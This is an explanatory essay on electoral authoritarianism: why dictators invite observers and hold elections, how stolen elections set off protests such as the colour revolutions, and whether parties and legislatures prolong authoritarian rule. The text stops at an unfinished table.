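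A government that cheats in elections may invite foreign observers despite the risk of being caught, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 40 of 100 governments are honest and 60 cheat. All the honest ones invite observers, and so do 45 of the cheats. The observers catch 30 of those cheats, which leaves 55 governments with a clean report. Since 40 of the 55 are honest, a donor can be about 73 per cent sure that any one of them is. The 15 governments that refused observers are all cheats. Inviting observers therefore gives a cheat a one in three chance of passing as probably honest, while refusing gives it none.

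Inviting election observers and cheating anyway makes sense only if a bad report harms a ruler little more than refusing to let observers in. Many rulers seem to have thought this was the case. Eduard Shevardnadze, president of Georgia, predicted that Westerners would make a fuss about electoral fraud for a few days and then calm down.

Hyde's main example of a government refusing to invite international observers is Iran's presidential election of 2009. President Barack Obama said he could not be sure what had happened at the polling stations because there had been no international observers, and others called their absence a sign of guilt. Many of these critics already suspected fraud for other reasons, so the case does not show that a refusal alone would have convinced them. Hyde also limits the argument to countries whose intentions are in doubt. Nobody expects a state with only one legal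 party to invite observers, and it would gain nothing by doing so.

### Elections after coups

Coups are a good place to look for the effect of foreign pressure because a coup leader has to choose between holding an election and keeping power. *Electoral Reversals* (Goemans and Marinov 2011), the draft of an article published in 2014, covers more than 200 coups between 1960 and 2001. Most successful coups before 1990 left their leaders durably in power, but 74 per cent of those after 1990 led to competitive elections within five years. The Monkey Cage's *Coups and Democracy* (2012), which summarises a later version, puts the share at two-thirds.

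"Coups and Democracy" (Marinov and Goemans, 2014) measures Western pressure by a country's dependence on Western aid. After the Cold War, the countries that depended most on aid were the first to hold elections after a coup. Between 1960 and 1990, aid made no difference to how soon elections came. This suggests that the conditions attached to the aid mattered more than the aid itself. But aid-dependent countries may also have differed in other ways that began to matter only after 1990, such as the strength of their protest movements.

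Goemans (2014), in *A coup for democracy?*, stresses that coup leaders had no other source of support after the Soviet Union collapsed. He also argues that the new conditions prevented some coups. In the formal model, an officer compares what he would get from a coup with what he has now. Suppose he values full power at 1 and life under an elected government at 0.5, and a coup has a 70 per cent chance of succeeding. The table shows the coup's expected value to him.

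| Chance of keeping power without an election | What he does after a successful coup | Value of attempting the coup |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (no foreign pressure) | Keeps power | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 |
| 40% (donors withhold aid) | Holds an election | 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 |

If he values the present government at 0.45, he attempts the coup in the first case but not in the second. If he values it at only 0.2, he attempts the coup in both. Pressure for elections should therefore reduce the number of coups, and those that still happen should tend to be against unpopular governments. Goemans reports that coups became less frequent after 1992.

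The model assumes that an election hands the decision to the voters, which is sometimes true. General Salou Djibo, who took power in Niger in 2010, held elections and left office, though only after securing immunity for himself and his fellow plotters. But a coup leader may instead run and make sure he wins. According to a 2016 Oxford University Press blog post, most countries that had a coup after 1991 ended up with some form of autocracy. This is consistent with the finding about competitive elections within five years, because a country can hold such an election and still not become a stable democracy.

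### Which dictators adopt elections

Coups account for only some of the dictatorships that introduced elections. In *The Strategic Origins of Electoral Authoritarianism* (2017), Michael Miller studied the years 1946 to 2010, using a single statistical model to estimate how likely each dictatorship without multiparty elections was to become an electoral autocracy and how likely it was to become a democracy.

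Dictatorships that depended on democracies for trade, military alliances, aid or membership of international organisations were more likely to introduce multiparty elections while remaining autocracies. So were those with low incomes and high inequality, which Miller takes as signs that voters are easier to control. Neither foreign ties nor these social conditions strongly predicted a move to full democracy, which depended mainly on how weak the regime was.

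In Miller's account, a dictator weighs the rewards that foreign governments offer for holding elections against the risks, which depend on conditions at home. A ruler who depends on Western aid and governs poor villages where his party controls the supply of fertiliser has good reason to hold elections. A ruler with the same aid but a large, independent middle class has more to fear from them.

These results suggest that Western pressure has helped to create electoral autocracies. Miller has also suggested that democracy promoters may be pursuing a long-term strategy, in which dictators accept institutions that eventually make their countries harder to rule as dictatorships. His data end in 2010, when Western influence was still strong, and cover only the adoption of elections, so they cannot show whether rulers who already hold elections would drop them if the pressure eased.

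### Less pressure from the West

Levitsky and Way (2020) write that very few countries could sustain outright dictatorship in the 1990s, and most of those had oil, a nuclear arsenal or a huge home market. Outright dictatorship is easier to sustain now. On 17 July 2025 the US State Department told its embassies to avoid commenting on the fairness or integrity of foreign elections unless the United States had a clear and compelling interest in doing so. The administration had already shut down the US Agency for International Development, a major funder of democracy programmes, and held back money that Congress had approved for the National Endowment for Democracy, which supports parties, unions and independent media abroad.

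Mali is a good test case because it had coups in 1991, 2012 and 2020. In 1991 the army overthrew Moussa Traoré's one-party government, which had fired on protesters, and Malians elected a president the next year. When soldiers seized power again in March 2012, The Monkey Cage cited Mali's dependence on Western aid as a reason for optimism. The country held a presidential election in 2013.

In Mali, foreign pressure led the junta to promise an election but not to hold one. The soldiers who took power in August 2020 promised elections by February 2022, then proposed to stay for up to five more years. In January 2022 the West African regional bloc, ECOWAS, closed its members' borders with Mali and froze the government's assets. It lifted these sanctions in July, after the junta set a new date of February 2024, but the junta missed that date too.

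Juntas in neighbouring Burkina Faso and Niger followed a similar course.

| Country | Most recent coup | First promise of elections | What the junta did instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mali | May 2021 | By February 2022 | Dissolved all parties by decree on 13 May 2025; in July 2025 a law gave General Assimi Goïta a five-year term, renewable without an election |
| Burkina Faso | September 2022 | By July 2024 | Extended its rule by five years in May 2024; abolished the electoral commission in July 2025; dissolved all parties in January 2026 |
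| Niger | July 2023 | Within three years | Gave General Abdourahamane Tiani a five-year term and dissolved all parties on 26 March 2025 |

The change in American policy cannot have caused all of this, since Mali and Burkina Faso had abandoned their election dates before 2025. Western governments still applied pressure by suspending much of their aid after these coups, but the juntas had found other support. Russian mercenaries began to arrive in Mali in December 2021, and French troops left the following year. In Niger, China's state oil company advanced the government 400 million dollars against future oil deliveries in April 2024. Neither Russia nor China asked for elections in return. This fits Goemans's argument that coup leaders gave in to donors in the 1990s because they had no alternative.

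The juntas say they cannot organise elections while jihadist groups control large parts of their territory. The fighting is a real obstacle, but it does not explain why the juntas also abolished the parties. Nord and colleagues name the return of military coups in the Sahel as one reason democracy in sub-Saharan Africa has fallen back to the level of the early 2000s.

### Soldiers who still hold elections

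Other military rulers have recently held elections. General Brice Oligui Nguema, who seized power in Gabon in August 2023, won a presidential election in April 2025 with about 95 per cent of the vote. Mamady Doumbouya of Guinea promised after his 2021 coup that he would not run for president. A new constitution later allowed him to run, and he won in December 2025 with 87 per cent. In Myanmar, the generals who took power in 2021 held an election in three rounds between December 2025 and January 2026. They had already dissolved the party that won the previous election, and their own party won easily.

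Goemans and Marinov's model leaves out the option of holding an election that the coup leader controls. He gives up little by holding such a vote and still gains some benefits abroad. An African Union charter bars people who seize power from standing in the election meant to restore constitutional government, yet the Union lifted its sanctions on Gabon within weeks of Oligui Nguema's victory. In November 2025 the US government cited Myanmar's planned election as a sign of progress when it announced that it would end protection from deportation for Myanmar's citizens.

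Support for such elections can also come from outside the West. China, which does not press other countries to become democracies, backed the vote in Myanmar, where it wants a stable government on its border. Myanmar's generals held that vote during a civil war, leaving out many areas they did not control, which weakens the Sahel juntas' excuse that they cannot hold elections while fighting.

Most autocracies still hold multiparty elections for the top office. Kuwait and Qatar stopped electing their parliaments in 2024, but neither had ever depended on Western aid, so they are weak evidence that elections end when foreign pressure declines. Foreign pressure therefore better explains why so many rulers introduced elections in the 1990s than why most of them still hold them. A ruler who has learned to win elections has his own uses for them, and abolishing them might provoke people who had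 tolerated losing.

Weaker pressure may instead lead rulers to rig elections more openly. Nord and colleagues find that the quality of elections was getting worse in 22 countries and better in 7 in 2025. In 2005, it was getting worse in 11 and better in 31. These counts include democracies, and the balance had shifted long before the United States changed its policy in 2025.

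## Stolen elections that bring rulers down

A ruler who holds elections, whether to please foreign donors or for reasons of his own, gives his opponents a fixed day when the whole country will be thinking about who should govern. If he cheats and people find out, he may lose power. An electoral revolution is the fall of a ruler through mass protest set off by a stolen or disputed election. The best-known examples, often called the colour revolutions, took place in Serbia in 2000, Georgia in 2003, Ukraine in 2004 and Kyrgyzstan in 2005.

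### Why people protest against fraud but put up with bribes

These four countries were among the most corrupt in the world, and their citizens had put up with the corruption for years. In *Enough! Electoral Fraud, Collective Action Problems, and Post-Communist Colored Revolutions*, Joshua Tucker (2007) asks why the same people filled the streets after an election. He treats bad government as a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain if enough people resisted, but each person does better by leaving it to others. A driver who refuses to bribe a policeman may spend the night in jail, and even if he doesn't, the police will go on taking bribes from everyone else.

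A stolen national election changes this calculation in two ways. It wrongs everyone on the same day, so people no longer have to decide whether to resist alone, and each protester in a large crowd runs a smaller risk of punishment. Protesters also have more to gain, because reversing the fraud would remove the government. Tucker therefore limits his argument to major fraud, meaning fraud that people believe changed the winner. Protesters must usually act before the declared winners take office, and foreign attention to the election may make a ruler more reluctant to shoot them.

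Suppose a city's police can arrest 100 protesters a day. A thousand determined people will protest if their risk of arrest is at most one in five. Another 10,000 will accept a risk of one in ten, and 100,000 more a risk of one in a hundred. On an ordinary day, each of the determined thousand expects to be almost alone and stays at home. After a stolen election, each expects at least 500 people in the main square, because they have all heard the same news. All thousand turn up, and the risk falls to one in ten. The 10,000 then join them, which lowers the risk to below one in a hundred, and the rest follow. If the police could arrest 300 people a day, the first thousand would face a risk of three in ten even if they all came, so the protest would never start.

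Tucker admits that people are still somewhat tempted to stay at home, because one more person makes little difference to a crowd of 100,000. He also tries to explain only why people protest, not whether they succeed. His argument implies that protesters may care more about the abuse than about the candidate who suffered from it. For example, the Kiev Post strongly supported Ukraine's Orange Revolution, but within half a year it was running editorials attacking the new president, Viktor Yushchenko.

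### From Manila to Bishkek

The Philippines had an electoral revolution well before the colour revolutions. In late 1985 President Ferdinand Marcos, under American pressure to prove that he had popular support, called an early election for February 1986. His opponent was Corazon Aquino, the widow of an assassinated opposition leader. A citizens' organisation, NAMFREL, ran a parallel count, in which volunteers independently added up the results from individual polling stations. It showed Aquino ahead, while the official count favoured Marcos. Some thirty computer operators walked out of the official counting centre, saying that the figures on display did not match their data. Two weeks after the vote, the defence minister and the deputy chief of the armed forces rebelled, and huge crowds shielded them from Marcos's troops. Marcos fled to Hawaii three days later.

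Slobodan Milošević also called an election months before his term as president of Yugoslavia was due to end. The opposition placed 25,000 monitors at polling stations and announced its own count within days. When the constitutional court annulled the vote, more than half a million people marched on Belgrade, and he resigned the next day.

The table compares the five cases. The last column gives the number of days from the vote to the ruler's resignation or flight, or, in Ukraine, to the court ruling that annulled the result.

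| Election | Official result | Evidence against it | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines, February 1986 | Marcos ahead by about 1.5 million votes | Volunteers' count: Aquino ahead by about 800,000 | 18 |
| Serbia (Yugoslav presidency), September 2000 | Vojislav Koštunica first with 48.2%, forcing a second round | Opposition count: Koštunica 55%, Milošević 35% | 12 |
| Georgia, November 2003 | President Shevardnadze's bloc first with 21%, Mikheil Saakashvili's party third with 18% | Observers' parallel count: Saakashvili's party first with about 26% | 21 |
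| Ukraine, November 2004 | Viktor Yanukovych 49.5%, Yushchenko 46.6% | Exit polls: Yushchenko 52%, Yanukovych 43% | 12 |
| Kyrgyzstan, February and March 2005 | Opposition won 6 of 75 seats | Observers reported vote-buying and barred candidates | 25 |

A losing opposition also has reason to produce flattering figures, so a rival count is not proof. In Ukraine, unusually, the opposition's claim could be tested, because the supreme court ordered a new vote and about 12,000 foreign observers watched it. Yushchenko won by 52.0 to 44.2 per cent, close to what the exit polls had shown. Kyrgyzstan had no rival national count. Its protests were also smaller and more violent than Ukraine's, and the parliament elected in the disputed vote stayed in place.

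A rival vote count gives the many people who suspect fraud a figure they can all cite. Little, Tucker and LaGatta use a formal model to explain why reports of fraud are so often central to protests after elections. They suggest that electoral rules may be enforceable only where somebody monitors the vote.

Ukraine's case is also unusual because President Leonid Kuchma's own institutions helped to defeat his chosen successor. Six days after the second round, parliament declared the results invalid, and the supreme court annulled them the following week. Both institutions had seldom opposed Kuchma, but their decisions gave the protesters a legal route to a new election.

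### Imitation, technique or weakness

The colour revolutions came so close together that they were almost certainly related. Mark Beissinger argues in *Structure and Example in Modular Political Phenomena* that each success gave activists elsewhere a model to copy. In spring 2003 Georgian activists visited Otpor, the Serbian youth movement that had helped to bring down Milošević. Within days of returning home, they founded their own movement, Kmara, with about twenty students and Otpor's clenched fist as its logo. It grew to 3,000 members. Fourteen leaders of Ukraine's Pora later trained in Serbia, and young Kyrgyz who had observed the Ukrainian election founded Kelkel at home.

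American money also helped. Beissinger reports that the United States spent $41 million on groups opposed to Milošević and $65 million on promoting democracy in Ukraine, but he regards these revolutions as local in origin. In his view, a successful example can make up for some local disadvantages, so revolutions happened in countries where they would otherwise have failed or never begun. Efforts to follow the example in Togo, Zimbabwe and Egypt in 2005 largely failed, though.

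In *Defeating Authoritarian Leaders in Postcommunist Countries*, Valerie Bunce and Sharon Wolchik stress how the opposition fought the election. They and their colleagues studied eleven elections between 1998 and 2008, relying mainly on more than 200 interviews. Their broader set of opposition victories includes Slovakia and Croatia, where rulers lost without a revolution. They argue that successful oppositions campaigned in a new way, registering voters, getting them to the polls, visiting neglected regions and preparing to check the count. In most of these countries the opposition had lost earlier elections held in similar circumstances, so its new methods are a plausible reason for the later victories.

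But the ruling group stayed in power after five of their eleven elections, in Armenia, Azerbaijan and Belarus. There too, opposition parties had formed coalitions and large protests had followed a rigged vote, so unity and protest cannot explain the difference by themselves. How an opposition campaigns may also depend on the ruler, because it can tour the provinces only if the police let it. Their earlier article, *International diffusion and postcommunist electoral revolutions* (Bunce and Wolchik, 2006), had already listed the long-term development of civil society among five factors that worked together.

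Lucan Way, who wrote *Competitive Authoritarianism* with Steven Levitsky, emphasises the ruler's weakness. As Tucker summarises his argument, the Orange Revolution succeeded because Kuchma had never consolidated an authoritarian regime. This fits the failures in Belarus well, since Alexander Lukashenko had a firmer hold on his officials than Kuchma did. But the argument is harder to test, because any regime that falls will look weak afterwards. The three explanations cover different stages. Imitation helps to explain why activists tried when they did, and technique helps to explain why they could prove the fraud and bring people out. The ruler's weakness bears most on whether he could stay in power after that.

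### When opposition parties unite

Opposition parties often help a ruler by running against each other, as Daniel arap Moi's opponents did in Kenya in 1992. In 2002, much of the opposition agreed to support one candidate, Mwai Kibaki, who beat Moi's chosen successor by two to one.

Opposition leaders have reason to unite only if they have a real chance of winning. Suppose 40 per cent of voters support the ruler and the other 60 per cent are split among three opposition leaders. If fraud can move 5 points to the ruler, a joint opposition candidate wins by 55 to 45. If fraud can move 15 points, the joint candidate loses by the same margin, and each leader may as well run alone and collect seats in parliament. The opposition's chances in Kenya improved in 2002 because Moi could not run again and several of his senior allies left the party over his choice of successor.

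Opposition leaders must also trust whichever of them becomes president, the same commitment problem that rulers have with their allies. Kibaki's partners soon accused him of breaking a signed agreement to share cabinet posts. In the Philippines, Salvador Laurel gave up his candidacy only when Aquino agreed to run under his party's name with him as her running mate. In Serbia, eighteen parties chose Koštunica, who came from a small party but polled better than their better-known leaders.

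A ruler can accidentally unite the opposition. In Belarus in 2020, the authorities jailed one leading challenger and refused to register another. Both campaigns then united behind Sviatlana Tsikhanouskaya, a political novice running in place of her jailed husband. She promised only to hold a new, fair election, so her partners did not have to trust her with power for long. Tucker adds that a single candidate also makes protest easier, because after the vote people hear one clear message about where to go and what to demand.

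### How much riskier an election year is

The colour revolutions are famous because they succeeded, so they cannot show how dangerous elections usually are for rulers. *Autocratic Elections* (Knutsen, Nygård and Wig, 2017) covers 259 autocratic regimes in 115 countries from 1946 to 2008. It counts a breakdown whenever one ruling group lost power to another, whether or not democracy followed. Only 10 per cent of the years in the data had an election for the chief executive, but 35 per cent of the 199 breakdowns happened in those years. Regimes broke down in about 18 of every 100 election years, compared with fewer than 4 of every 100 other years.

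An uprising is only one way a stolen election can bring down a ruler. Rivals in the elite may seize power because protests show them that the public would support a coup, or the ruler's own allies may remove him to avoid being overthrown with him. In Guatemala in March 1982, the regime's candidate won the presidency amid allegations of fraud, and army officers took power within weeks. Knutsen and colleagues point out that this coup may have had another cause, because the army already resented the president's choice of successor.

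The same doubt applies to the figures as a whole, since a ruler may call an election because he is already in trouble, or hold one on his way out. Knutsen and colleagues allowed for income, economic growth, army size and the regime's age, and still found the risk of breakdown about five times higher in an election year than five years later. The effect shrank but remained large when they excluded breakdowns in which the ruler had not stood for election. The short-term danger also remained when they used the spread of elections in other countries to identify elections that a ruler's own troubles were less likely to have caused.

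In the longer run, elections seem to make regimes safer. Knutsen and colleagues attribute this to what rulers learn from the results, the organisation they build to win, and the legitimacy they gain. In one of their models, the benefit outweighs the initial danger after about six years, or about four if legislative elections count too. But according to their shorter article, *You'd think dictators would avoid elections. Here's why they don't* (2017), dictatorships have held an election every fifth year on average. Many rulers would therefore face the next dangerous year before they had gained much from the last election.

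The long-term benefit is also much less certain than the short-term danger, and it disappears in some versions of the analysis. The overall pattern appears only in elections where more than one party may legally run, which supports the idea that elections are dangerous because they help opponents act together.

Jason Brownlee's *Portents of Pluralism*, a study of 158 regimes between 1975 and 2004, suggests that elections may affect when a regime falls more than whether it does. Brownlee found that competitive authoritarian regimes were not especially prone to losing power, but were more likely than others to give way to an electoral democracy when they fell.

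If elections are dangerous because everyone knows the date in advance, a ruler might gain by changing it. Nygård (2020) argues in *Timing Matters* that dictators may offset some of the risk by holding elections less regularly. But Marcos and Milošević both called early elections and lost power within three weeks of the vote.

### What rulers learned

Governments studied the colour revolutions as closely as activists did. Beissinger reports that by 2007 most post-Soviet rulers had taken steps to prevent one, and he expected few more to succeed. In a 2009 post on The Monkey Cage, Tucker described one lesson these rulers may have drawn, which was to rig elections before polling day. A ruler who keeps every serious opponent off the ballot can win without falsifying the count.

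Lukashenko followed this advice only in part in 2020, when he let Tsikhanouskaya run. The official result gave her 10 per cent, or about 588,000 votes. An online platform called Holas ("Voice") had asked voters to report their choice and photograph their ballots. More than a million people took part, and far more of them reported voting for Tsikhanouskaya than the official count gave her. Some polling station commissions also posted honest results that showed her winning. Because Holas users were self-selected, its figures cannot show her true share of the vote, but they show that the official one was false.

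Police arrested nearly 7,000 people in the first few days and beat many of them. This brought out larger crowds, and workers at several state factories went on strike. Mass arrests stopped the protest from starting in the invented city, but in Belarus they angered people who might have stayed at home. Some policemen resigned, but no commander changed sides. In late August Vladimir Putin announced that he had formed a reserve of Russian police to send if necessary. Belarusian police kept up the arrests through the autumn, and the protests gradually died out.

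In Venezuela the opposition had much better evidence. María Corina Machado won its primary in 2023, and when the authorities barred her from running, she backed Edmundo González, a retired diplomat. Venezuelan law lets party witnesses have a copy of the tally sheet that each voting machine prints. After the vote of 28 July 2024, volunteers collected and scanned these sheets, and the opposition published those from more than four-fifths of the machines. The published sheets showed González with 67 per cent and President Nicolás Maduro with 30. The electoral authority declared Maduro the winner by 52 to 43 and never published results by polling station.

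Protests broke out across the country the next day. The security forces arrested about 2,000 people, more than 20 died, and the military command declared its loyalty to Maduro. González went into exile in September. Many foreign governments refused to recognize Maduro as president because of the tally sheets, but he began a new term in January 2025 and remained in power until 3 January 2026, when American forces captured him in Caracas and flew him to New York to face drug charges. His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over, and most of the government stayed in place.

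In Cameroon's election in late 2025, the authorities barred Maurice Kamto, the runner-up in the previous election, from standing against Paul Biya, who was 92 and had been president since 1982. Many opposition voters turned to Issa Tchiroma Bakary, who had been a minister until that June. He claimed about 55 per cent of the vote based on his own tallies, but the official result gave him 35 per cent and Biya 54. Security forces killed protesters, Tchiroma fled abroad, and Biya began an eighth term.

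In Guinea-Bissau, both President Umaro Sissoco Embaló and his main opponent claimed victory in the presidential election. Soldiers seized power the day before the results were due, and the electoral commission later said that armed men had taken the tally sheets. Embaló lost office, but his opponents accused him of arranging the coup to avoid defeat. If they are right, the coup was a way to steal the election without announcing a false result.

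### Why the soldiers' choice mattered

The clearest difference between the rulers who fell after stolen elections and those who survived is what the security forces did. Tucker notes that in all four colour revolutions they refrained from armed attacks on the protesters. In the Philippines, part of the army joined the protest. In Belarus, Venezuela and Cameroon, the commanders stayed loyal and their men used force, as they did in Tanzania in 2025. Neither proof of fraud nor the size of the protests distinguishes the two groups. Venezuela's opposition had far better evidence than Kyrgyzstan's, but only Kyrgyzstan's ruler fell. The crowds in Minsk in 2020 were several times larger than those in Bishkek in 2005, but the ruler of Belarus stayed in office.

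Soldiers face a similar problem to protesters. An officer who refuses an order alone risks prison, but he is fairly safe if most of his colleagues refuse too. He also has to consider who will be in power afterward. Kuchma was leaving office, so Ukrainian officers had to think about his successor, whereas Lukashenko and Maduro clearly meant to stay. Officers who have already beaten or killed protesters have more to fear from a new government, which may make them more loyal as repression goes on.

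Foreign allies can also change what officers expect. The Reagan administration told Marcos to step down. In Georgia, the Russian foreign minister visited the protesters before seeing Shevardnadze, and probably helped persuade him to resign. Three years earlier, the same minister had flown to Belgrade and congratulated Koštunica on his victory. Milošević conceded that evening, although protesters had seized the parliament the day before. By contrast, Putin had publicly promised to help Lukashenko.

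These cases are few, and knowing the outcome influences how people later judge a ruler's strength. Before the 2000 vote, Milošević had survived several lost wars and months of protest in the winter of 1996 to 1997, and he expected to win easily. In August 2020, many observers thought Lukashenko was about to fall.

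## Rulers with and without these institutions compared

The rulers who fell after stolen elections had parliaments and ruling parties, but so did most of those who survived. Individual cases cannot show whether these institutions protect rulers on the whole. Political scientists have tried to find out by comparing large numbers of rulers with and without them.

### How long rulers last

Gandhi and Przeworski (2007), in *Authoritarian Institutions and the Survival of Autocrats*, studied dictators in 139 countries between 1946 and 1996. They first estimated whether each ruler should have had no parties in his legislature, one party or several. The estimate depended on whether he was a monarch, a soldier or a civilian, whether minerals made up more than half of exports, and which parties he had inherited. It also depended on how often earlier rulers had lost power and how many other countries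 were democracies.

They then compared these estimates with the number of parties each ruler actually had. The 79 rulers who had fewer parties than predicted lasted 3.3 years on average, while those who had at least as many as predicted lasted 8.4 years. This is compatible with Gandhi's later finding of no significant difference in tenure, because only rulers who misjudge their situation and allow too few parties should fall early.

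Other results fit this theory less well. Rulers who allowed more parties than predicted lasted longest, at 9.4 years, although the theory does not clearly explain why they would outlast rulers who matched the prediction. Among rulers who matched it, those with a single party lasted 9.1 years and those with several parties only 5.3, although the theory implies that all rulers in this group should have lasted about equally long. Gandhi and Przeworski call the long tenure of single-party rulers an open puzzle.

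Boix and Svolik compared leaders with and without an elected legislature in the 2009 version of their paper. Leaders without one were about three times as likely to lose power in a coup or revolt. After allowing for income, economic growth and other differences, they estimate that a legislature cuts the risk of a coup to about an eighth of what it would otherwise be.

An eightfold difference in coup risk would be very large. A ruler with an 8 per cent risk each year has a 57 per cent chance of a coup within ten years, while at 1 per cent a year the chance is below 10 per cent. But in the same data, leaders with legislatures lasted only about two and a half years longer than those without, which is a reason to treat the eightfold figure with caution.

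Ezrow and Frantz, in *State institutions and the survival of dictatorships*, looked at whole regimes, which can outlive several rulers.

| Study | What it compares | Average time in power |
|---|---|---|
| Gandhi and Przeworski | Rulers with fewer parties than predicted | 3.3 years |
| | Rulers with as many as predicted, or more | 8.4 years |
| Boix and Svolik | Leaders without a legislature | 6.1 years |
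| | Leaders with a legislature | 8.5 years |
| Ezrow and Frantz | Regimes with neither a party nor a legislature | 3.5 years |
| | Regimes with at least one party | 8.5 years |
| | Regimes with at least one party and a legislature | 18 years |

Ezrow and Frantz think institutions help regimes mainly when one leader replaces another, always a dangerous moment. Parties and legislatures make it more likely that the change follows established procedures, such as an election held because of a term limit, and these changes threaten a regime much less than irregular ones. But a regime that is already secure also finds it easier to follow its own procedures. Guinea's regime had institutions, but they did not save it when Sékou Touré died.

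### Cause and effect

The averages in the table are misleading in one respect, because a regime has to survive for a while before it can set up these institutions. Suppose parliaments have no effect on survival, and 40 of 100 regimes collapse after two years and the other 60 after twelve. If every regime that reaches its fourth year opens a parliament then, those with parliaments will have lasted twelve years and those without only two.

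In Ezrow and Frantz's data, about one regime in five has neither a party nor a legislature in its first year, but only 11 per cent have neither in their last. Of 236 regimes between 1946 and 2009, only four never had either. Ezrow and Frantz take this as a sign that rulers recognise how useful the institutions are, but it also means that regimes without them are mostly young.

Pepinsky (2014) raises a deeper objection in *The Institutional Turn in Comparative Authoritarianism*, a review of three prominent books on ruling parties. He argues that the institutions may be by-products of more basic political, social and economic relations. This is a particular problem for researchers who believe that rulers choose institutions to suit their circumstances, because those circumstances may then explain both the choice and the ruler's survival.

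A ruler may depend on five generals of roughly equal strength. None of them dares to attempt a coup, because the other four would stop him. The ruler cannot ignore any of them, so he sets up a council with a seat for each. A researcher might credit the council for the absence of coups, but the balance between the generals could have produced both.

The bias can also run the other way. If frightened rulers are the ones who set up parliaments, parliaments will be most common where rulers are in the most danger, and will seem less useful than they are. Researchers can adjust for income or past coups, but nobody has a good measure of how frightened a ruler is or how evenly matched his generals are.

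Meng argues that ruling parties are too common to explain much. The same objection applies to legislatures, which dictatorships had 85 per cent of the time between 1946 and 2008. In her view, both often add to a ruler's power instead of limiting it. Sékou Touré used his party to spread his own ideas, and Guinea's National Assembly met twice a year to approve the laws and budgets he sent it. In data that record only whether a legislature exists, Guinea looks the same as Kuwait, whose parliament passed laws against the ministers' wishes.

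Hecht (2025) writes in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Legislative Power-Sharing and Autocratic Survival* that there is only limited empirical support for the common belief that legislatures stabilise dictatorships by helping leaders commit to sharing power with insiders. He built *The Legislative Power-Sharing in Non-Democracies Dataset*, which estimates how much real influence legislatures have over policy and state resources. It includes every non-democratic regime from 1946 to 2023, with 6,814 observations, each covering one country in one year.

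Nobody can observe this influence directly, so Hecht estimates it, with a margin of error, using a latent variable model, which infers a hidden quantity from observable data. These estimates let researchers examine whether rulers become safer when their parliaments gain influence, which they cannot do with data that only record whether a parliament exists. Pepinsky's objection would still apply, since a ruler might give his parliament more influence because he already felt safe.

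### Which coups become less likely

Separating kinds of coup gives better evidence. Kim and Sudduth's *Political institutions and coups in dictatorships* covers 310 coup attempts in dictatorships between 1946 and 2010. In 117 of them, which Kim and Sudduth call reshuffling coups, the plotters wanted to replace the ruler but keep the same group in power, as Argentina's officers did when they replaced the head of their junta in 1970. The other 193 were regime-change coups, which aimed to remove the whole ruling group, as when Libyan officers overthrew the monarchy in 1969.

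They expected institutions to prevent only reshuffling coups. Members of the ruling coalition can use a party committee or a parliament to watch and restrain the ruler, so they have less need to remove him by force. Someone outside the coalition, such as a captain in a provincial barracks, has no seat in these bodies, and no vote there could put his own group in power.

The results fit this expectation. The yearly probability of a reshuffling coup is 3.9 per cent without a ruling party and 1.9 per cent with one, and having a legislature is associated with a similar difference. To answer Pepinsky's objection, Kim and Sudduth repeated the analysis after matching cases with and without institutions on income, population, economic growth and coup history. The table converts some of these estimates into approximate changes in the yearly risk of a coup.

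| Institution | Risk of a reshuffling coup | Risk of a regime-change coup |
|---|---|---|
| Any party that supports the regime | −50% | −17% |
| Party whose leadership can decide policy independently of the ruler | −76% | −27% |
| Party with local branches | −52% | −26% |
| Legislature without opposition parties | −66% | −11% |
| Legislature with opposition parties | −22% | −6% |

The figures for regime-change coups could easily be due to chance, as could the 22 per cent for legislatures with opposition parties. The other results for reshuffling coups are statistically significant.

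Parties that can disagree with the ruler are associated with a much larger fall in coup risk than parties in general. This fits the idea that institutions work by restraining him, and is harder to explain if parties exist only where rulers are already safe. Legislatures made up of regime insiders are also associated with lower coup risk than those that admit the opposition, which supports Boix and Svolik's view that institutions help a ruler's allies trust him. Because the study covers only coups, it provides little evidence on whether giving opponents seats prevents protest.

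Kim and Sudduth's claim that institutions have no meaningful effect on regime-change coups is weaker. They count an effect as meaningful only if it lowers the yearly probability of such a coup, which averages 4.2 per cent, by at least 3.4 points, so even a party that halved the risk would not qualify. Their main estimate for parties is consistent with anything from a cut of nearly half to an increase of about a fifth. *Dictators beware! Creating nominally democratic institutions won't prevent your overthrow*, Sudduth's short article for general readers, is therefore right that institutions have a proven effect on only a minority of coup attempts, but its title overstates the evidence.

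*Authoritarian Institutions and Regime Survival*, which covers 108 countries between 1946 and 2002, finds that dictatorships with legislatures are less likely to be replaced by a new dictatorship, while those with parties are more likely to become democracies. Party leaders may accept democracy more readily because they have an organisation that can compete in elections. If so, a party protects a ruler from his colleagues but makes it easier for them to give up the regime.

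Institutions that bring powerful insiders together probably make those insiders less likely to overthrow the ruler, especially if they can disagree with him. Matching cannot rule out hidden differences, but it is hard to see why such differences would reduce one kind of coup so much more than the other. The evidence that parliaments add years to a ruler's time in power is much weaker.

### Countries that live on a few exports

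If rulers adopt institutions because they need other people, those who need fewer people should have fewer institutions. Boix and Svolik tested this using the range of goods a country exports. A ruler who controls one oilfield or copper mine can pay hired subordinates with the proceeds, but a ruler whose country exports many products depends on people who could withhold their cooperation.

They used an index that adds up the squares of each product's share of exports. A country with one export scores 1, and a country with five equal exports scores 0.2. In a given year, a dictator without a legislature had about a one in eight chance of creating one if his country scored 0.2, and about one in 28 if it scored 1. If these chances stayed the same for ten years, about three-quarters of the rulers with varied exports would create a legislature, compared with three in ten of those with a single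 export.

Foreign support had a similar effect. The end of the Cold War reduced that support, and the yearly chance that the ruler of a country with a single export would create a legislature then rose from 3.6 to 6.9 per cent. Boix and Svolik conclude that rulers who lose support from abroad have to share more power at home. Pressure from donors for elections would have had the same effect, so the timing cannot show which was responsible.

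Oil alone made no significant difference in their data, but Gandhi and Przeworski found that mineral exporters let fewer parties into their legislatures. Both results can be true, because an oil-rich ruler may be as likely as any other to have a parliament but less likely to let parties into it, as in Kuwait.

The same statistics also fit two explanations. Boix and Svolik think export concentration makes a ruler stronger than his allies, while Gandhi and Przeworski think it reduces his need for ordinary citizens to work and invest. Both are probably true of a ruler with a single oilfield.

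### Five countries without an elected parliament

Gandhi and Przeworski also found that monarchs and military rulers had a legislature about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 92.5 per cent for civilian dictators. They point out that a king already has a royal family and a general an army, whereas a civilian has to build an organisation. The countries that now lack an elected parliament fit this pattern fairly well.

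| Country | Last election for a national parliament | What remains |
|---|---|---|
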